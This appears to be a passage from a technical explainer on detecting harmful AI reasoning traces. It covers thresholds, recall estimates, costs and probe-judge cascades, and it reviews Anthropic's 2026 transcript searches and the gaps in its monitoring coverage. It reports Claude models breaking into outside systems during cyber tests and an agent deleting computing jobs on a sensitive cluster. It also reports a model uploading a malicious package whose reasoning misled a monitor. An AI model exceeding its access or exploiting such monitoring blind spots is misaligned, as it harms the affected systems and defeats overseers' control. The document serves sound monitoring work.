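If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a trace is worth flagging when its probability of being harmful is above about 1%. This probability has to describe ordinary traffic, and a detector tuned on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless traces overstates it. On such a set, a probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. If only one trace in 1,000 is harmful in ordinary traffic, the odds fall to 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%, which is just below the cut-off. This conversion assumes that both the harmful and the harmless traces in ordinary traffic resemble their counterparts in the test set.

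Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds of their Gemini probes by minimising a weighted average of error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. They gave the last a low weight because they consider it acceptable to flag such questions occasionally.

These weights apply to error rates, not to individual prompts, so a missed attack can count for more than a false alarm even though the false-alarm rate is weighted ten times as heavily as the miss rate. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate affects 999 times as many prompts as a one-point rise in the miss rate, so one missed attack counts as much as about 100 false alarms. If one prompt in 100,000 is an attack, a miss counts as much as about 10,000 false alarms. A team that copies the weights without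 checking its base rate may end up with priorities it didn't intend.

A single threshold may also not suit traces of all lengths, because false alarms can build up as a trace gets longer. Setting separate thresholds for short and long traces avoids this, if the team has enough harmless examples of each.

### Estimating recall when harm is rare

Reviewers can measure precision by checking what the detector flagged. Recall is harder to measure, because the harmful traces it missed are among hundreds of thousands that nobody has read. If 0.1% of traces are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten harmful ones and take 750 hours to read, even if every trace were short. If the detector had caught eight of the ten, its estimated recall would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 94%.

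Planting known harmful passages in harmless traces takes much less work than finding natural ones. If a detector catches 320 of 400 planted passages, its recall is 80%, with a 95% interval from 76% to 84%. If 40 of those passages are two sentences long and the detector catches 24 of them, its recall on short passages is 60%, with an interval from 45% to 74%. An evaluation therefore needs many planted passages at each length and position that matters. The intervals account only for chance. Recall on natural harm could be much lower, because natural harm may be vaguer than the planted passages or fit more closely into the surrounding reasoning.

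Sampling the traces that the detector passed gives an estimate for natural harm. In the example with a 5% false-alarm rate, it works like this:

1. Reviewers check all 50,750 flagged traces and confirm 800 as harmful.
2. They read a random 10,000 of the 949,250 unflagged traces and find 2 harmful ones.
3. Each trace in the sample represents about 95 unflagged traces, so the detector missed an estimated 190.
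4. Estimated recall is 800 / (800 + 190), or 81%.

The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a count of two. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, the 95% interval for the expected count runs from 0.24 to 7.22. Multiplying by 95 gives between 23 and 686 missed traces, so recall could be from 54% to 97%. Even if the count had been zero, there could still be about 285 missed traces, which would put recall at 74%.

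Stratified sampling uses the reviewers' time better. The team divides the unflagged traces into groups, reads a larger fraction of the groups most likely to contain harm, and scales up each group's count separately. Suppose the detector missed 200 harmful traces, 150 of them among the 50,000 that scored just below the threshold. Splitting the sample of 10,000 equally between this group and the rest cuts the standard error of the estimated number of misses from about 138 to 102.

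The improvement is modest because the low-scoring group still contains 50 of the misses, and each trace sampled from it now represents 180 others. Skipping that group would be a mistake, because a detector that fails to recognise a whole type of harm may give it very low scores, and the misses could then all be in that group. Using a second detector of a different kind to form the groups might find more of the misses.

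The calculations so far assume that reviewers never make mistakes, but people tend to miss rare targets. If reviewers found only 80% of known harmful traces planted in the sample, the estimated number of missed traces would rise from 190 to about 237.

### What each kind of check costs

The next table estimates the cost of checking 1,000 traces. It assumes that a small guard model costs $0.10 per million tokens, a frontier judge costs $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, and a reviewer costs $40 an hour. It also assumes that the judge writes 400 tokens per trace. The estimates leave out the detectors' instructions, which would add noticeably to the cost of checking short traces.

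| Check | 1,000 short traces | 1,000 long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, run as the model writes | $0.001 | $0.01 |
| Guard model, one call | $0.15 | $4.40 |
| Guard model with sharpened attention | $0.23 | $7.70 |
| Guard model with windows | $0.29 | $12.80 |
| Frontier judge | $10.50 | $137 |
| Person | $2,990 | $87,400 |

The probe's figures come from Kramár and colleagues' estimate that a probe costs over 10,000 times less than a language model when the monitored model has already computed the activations.

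According to the token budgets in *LongGuard*, windows processed 2.94 times as many tokens as a single call at 32,768 words, and sharpened attention processed 1.76 times as many. At 1,024 words, the ratios were 1.97 and 1.55. These figures are for the routed versions of both methods, which make a second attempt only if the first verdict is "safe".

That design explains why sharpening takes fewer than two full calls per text on average. On the longest texts, the six guards flagged about 23% on the first call and needed a second for the other 77%, for an average of about 1.77 calls. More than half of those texts were harmful. On almost entirely harmless traffic, the guards would flag fewer texts on the first call and need more second calls. If they kept their average false-alarm rate of 16%, the averages would rise to about 1.8 full calls for sharpening and 3.1 for windows.

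Labelling every sentence can also be cheap. Kakkar and colleagues paid $22.38 to have Claude Sonnet 4.6 label all 56,931 sentences in HarmThoughts, or 2.2 cents a trace. They used 33.8 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens, which would cost about $106 at the judge prices assumed above. They probably had a discount for batch processing or for reusing text the model had already processed.

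The token count is also surprisingly low. It averages 593 input tokens per sentence, even though each sentence came with its whole trace and an average trace is about 1,500 tokens. Claude may have labelled several sentences per request, or the count may leave out reused text. If every sentence needed its own request and no text were reused, the cost would grow with the square of the trace's length, because doubling the length doubles both the number of requests and the text in each.

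Writing out an analysis can account for most of the cost of checking a short input. Islam and colleagues compared LR-Guard, which reasons without writing out the steps, with its teacher model, which writes them out. LR-Guard was 19.4 times faster on one prompt at a time and 10.9 times faster on 50 at once. The saving should be smaller on a long trace, where most of the work is reading. In the table, the 400 written tokens account for more than half of the judge's cost on short traces but only 4% on long ones.

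Human review of false alarms can cost far more than running the detector. Running the guard on a million short traces costs about $150, but at a 5% false-alarm rate, human review of the 50,750 flagged traces costs about $152,000. Sending those traces to the frontier judge first would cost about $530, and correctly clearing even half of them would save roughly $76,000 in review. The judge might also wrongly clear some harmful traces, which would lower recall.

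### Cascades with two thresholds

A cascade runs a low-compute detector on every trace and a high-compute detector only on uncertain cases. The low-compute detector passes traces that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper one. The high-compute detector classifies the rest.

The next table shows a hypothetical probe and judge applied to the million traces. The judge has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate on the uncertain traces.

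| Probe score | Harmful traces | Harmless traces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the lower threshold | 100 | 919,000 | The probe passes all of them |
| Between the thresholds | 300 | 79,500 | The judge flags 270 harmful and 795 harmless |
| Above the upper threshold | 600 | 500 | The probe flags all of them |

The cascade catches 870 harmful traces and raises 1,295 false alarms, for a precision of 40%. It calls the judge on 8% of the traces. If the judge had the same error rates on all million traces, using it alone would catch 900 and raise 9,990 false alarms, for a precision of 8%. The uncertain traces may also be harder for the judge, which would make the cascade less accurate than this.

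To choose the thresholds of their cascade, Kramár and colleagues started with a language model deciding every case. They ranked the cases by probe score and reassigned them to the probe, working inward from both ends of the ranking. At each step, they chose the end where the probe would add the least error for each language model call saved. Some steps reduced the error, because the probe was right where the language model was wrong. Sending more cases to the language model can therefore increase a cascade's error, even though it is the better detector.

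Gemini 2.5 Flash alone had a weighted error of 2.04%, and the rolling-mean probe alone had 2.64%. A cascade in which the probe passed about 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either. According to Kramár and colleagues, a cascade can beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. If all prompts were equally long, passing 8% of them to Flash would cost about one-twelfth as much as running Flash on all of them, so either the deferred prompts were much shorter than average or the two figures come from different settings of the cascade.

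The saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy, because the confidence intervals are wide and overlap at most settings. The researchers also identified the best settings from the test results, which can make those settings look slightly better than they would on new data. They tested users' prompts about cyberattacks, so the best share to defer could be quite different for reasoning traces.

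The judge never receives the 100 harmful traces below the lower threshold, so even a perfect judge would leave the cascade's recall at 90%. The danger of missing harmful traces this way is greatest when the first stage is prone to dilution, as when a probe averages its scores over a long trace.

A team can reduce this risk by using long traces with short harmful passages to set the lower threshold. It can also send the judge a random sample of the traces that the probe passed. A 1% sample would add about 9,200 calls and catch only about one of the 100 missed traces, so its main use would be to show, over time, that the probe was missing harmful traces.

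### Anthropic's reviews of its own transcripts

In September 2026, Anthropic described a two-stage search that works much like a cascade. The company was looking for other cases after Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The first stage searched roughly 481 million transcripts for hints that a model could reach the internet, for example a web address or a public IP address. It passed 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. At an illustrative one cent per transcript, reviewing these would have cost $92,000, compared with $4.8 million for all 481 million.

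The search found all four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is encouraging but weak evidence of high recall, because the 95% interval extends down to 40%. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than any that remain. If the first stage recognised no sign of internet access in a transcript, that transcript would never have reached Claude.

Anthropic began an earlier, much smaller search on July 23 and had identified three incidents by the next day. That search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have had internet access. It left out a group in which Claude also had access, and Anthropic found the fourth incident there in August. The detector could not have caught that incident in the first search because those transcripts were never in its input.

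Routine monitoring has larger gaps in coverage. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report, lists how much internal traffic two offline monitors read. In the table, "extended thinking" means the model's output includes reasoning.

| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Extended-thinking output from common agent software | Claude Opus 4.6, output only | 100% |
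| Extended-thinking output with signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.6, output only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | Claude Opus 4.8, prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.8, prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Claude Opus 4.8, prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Another stage filters out false positives and leaves about 50 agent sessions a week for researchers to review. If each were 32,768 words long, reading them all in full would take 109 hours.

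Sampling limits recall, however accurate the monitor is. If 0.2% of outputs are sampled, a harmful output that occurs once has a 1 in 500 chance of reaching the monitor. If the same behaviour recurs in independently sampled outputs, the monitor has a 50% chance of reading at least one instance after about 350 occurrences. Low sampling rates can therefore reveal a common problem but are unsuitable for catching a rare one. According to the same commentary, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

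Some activity had no monitoring. In one case, an agent deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster, and staff learned of it from the deletion itself. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has expanded offline monitoring to most other internal uses of frontier agents.

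A separate review covered about 133 million contractor chats that had run without filters for biological threats. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 checked every message written by a person and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. All but 62 of the flagged transcripts came from deliberate safety testing, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

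So few flags made human review easy, but a low flag count can mean either that harm was rare or that the detector missed most of it. Planting harmful conversations or checking a sample of unflagged ones would help distinguish the two. The review also checked what people had written, so it doesn't show how well Sonnet 5 would find harm in a model's reasoning.

The incidents also provide a rare test of monitors on real reasoning traces. Anthropic ran new offline monitors on the transcripts, including the models' reasoning. They caught every incident except the one involving Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and that no real harm was occurring. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. There were too few incidents to estimate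 how often reasoning misleads a monitor, but the miss shows that checking every trace would not by itself have been enough.
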